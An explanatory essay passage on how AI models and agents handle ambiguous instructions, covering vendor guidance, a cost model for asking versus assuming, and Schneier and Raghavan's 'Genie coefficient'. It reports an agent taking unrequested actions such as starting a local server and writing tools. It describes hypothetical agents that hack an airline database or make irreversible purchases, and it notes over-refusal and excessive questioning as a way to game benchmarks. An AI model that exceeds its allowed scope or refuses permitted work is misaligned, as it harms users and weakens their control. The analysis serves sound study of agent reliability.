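The same guide has different advice for other situations, and the guidance for GPT-6.2, in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, combines several of its ideas.

| Guidance | Situation | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Designing an interface | Take the simplest valid reading and add nothing |
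| GPT-5.2 | Unclear questions in general | Point out the ambiguity, then ask up to three questions or give two or three labelled readings |
| GPT-5.2 | Research on the web | Ask nothing and cover every plausible intent |
| GPT-6.2 | Longer tasks | Make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and continue |

For legal, financial and safety-related answers, the GPT-5.2 guide adds a final check for unstated assumptions. The check would only catch assumptions the model can identify, so it is more likely to catch a missing date than an overlooked meaning of a word.

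When the user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation, so OpenAI suggests telling it to stop only for a significant change in the scope of the task, a real obstacle, a decision that belongs to the user, or an irreversible or destructive action. The older models in *Knowing but Not Showing* had the opposite fault of almost never asking, though they were answering short factual questions.

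OpenAI also describes a tool that lets GPT-6.2 ask a question and carry on with any work that doesn't depend on the answer, so asking holds up less work. If this lowers c from 3 to 1 in the calculation, asking becomes better than stating an assumption whenever p is below about 0.83, instead of 0.33.

If a model states its assumption about a word's meaning only in a progress update, the user may miss it. GPT-6.2 writes these updates during a long task, and the software collapses them when the final answer appears. OpenAI's sample prompt therefore asks for a final answer that makes sense on its own, and the assumption needs to be stated there.

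Developers can also limit how many questions a model asks. One coding tool, documented on Mintlify, generates up to five clarifying questions and ranks them by impact multiplied by uncertainty. This score is close to the term (1 − p)L, the chance of a wrong reading multiplied by the loss it would cause. The tool asks one question at a time and often offers multiple-choice answers with one recommended, which should save the user some effort.

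### Agents that act on one reading

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as editing files or buying tickets, instead of only replying. If it acts on the wrong reading of a prompt, the user has something to undo. Misunderstandings by Siri or Alexa were mostly annoying, but an agent with access to a bank account can misunderstand a request and spend money as a result. Schneier and Raghavan attribute this greater risk largely to the harness, the ordinary code around a model that controls when it runs and which tools it can use.

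Agents may also take many steps before the user sees anything. Schneier and Raghavan describe how the developer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable to find the cause of a stray scroll bar in a web app. Fable found the bug, but along the way it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and started a local web server, none of which Willison had requested. In a task with that many steps, a misreading of the prompt at the start could affect all the later work.

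The essay proposes a "Genie coefficient" to measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the system did. The name plays on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. Schneier and Raghavan distinguish two kinds of failure. A "Dionysus" genie takes the request too literally and does the wrong thing, such as changing your phone number because you asked it to deal with spam calls. A "golem" genie does the right thing but causes harm in the process, such as hacking an airline's database to book your flight.

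The golem cases have little to do with ambiguous words, because the agent understood the goal but ignored unstated limits. Even the Dionysus cases mostly involve readings that no reasonable person would hold, as when an agent buys a coffee plantation for a user who wants a cup of coffee.

"Delete the odd log files" is a better example of an ambiguous instruction, because it could mean the odd-numbered files or the ones that look out of place. Schneier and Raghavan would judge an agent by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean, but reasonable people could disagree about this one. A benchmark would need to score whether the agent checked which meaning was intended, as well as which files it deleted.

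The agent can also make a mistake easier to undo. In one example in the 2025 *Model Spec*, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the model offers to archive them instead so that the user can recover them. Similarly, an agent could move the odd-numbered log files to a separate folder and report what it had done. That would bring d back down from 20 to 4, and at p = 0.5 stating the assumption would again be better than asking, at 2.3 compared with 3. The agent has no such option once it has sent an email.

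When an agent has to ask, it can cover several assumptions in one question instead of asking about each separately. In another of OpenAI's examples, the model asks the user to confirm its plan before it books a business trip to London. The plan includes non-stop flights, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for making the reservations.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the new *Model Spec* keeps this example, and also describes one about a standing instruction. A user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate fondant, the model should check once and order it if they confirm. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it should order them without asking, because the earlier instruction plainly wasn't about that.

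Schneier and Raghavan want benchmarks to weight each failure by the harm it would cause, and to test the same request in contexts that call for different actions. They also warn against measuring misreadings alone, since a model could get a perfect score by refusing to act or by asking the user far too many questions. Their essay proposes benchmarks but reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how often agents act on the wrong reading.

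Schneier and Raghavan hold the system responsible, not the user, if it acts against the reasonable meaning of an instruction. One reader, Chris Heinz, objected that anyone who chooses to use an unreliable tool is responsible for the result. Neither view settles the case of the log files, where both meanings are reasonable. If the agent had asked first, there would at least be a record of which meaning the user approved.
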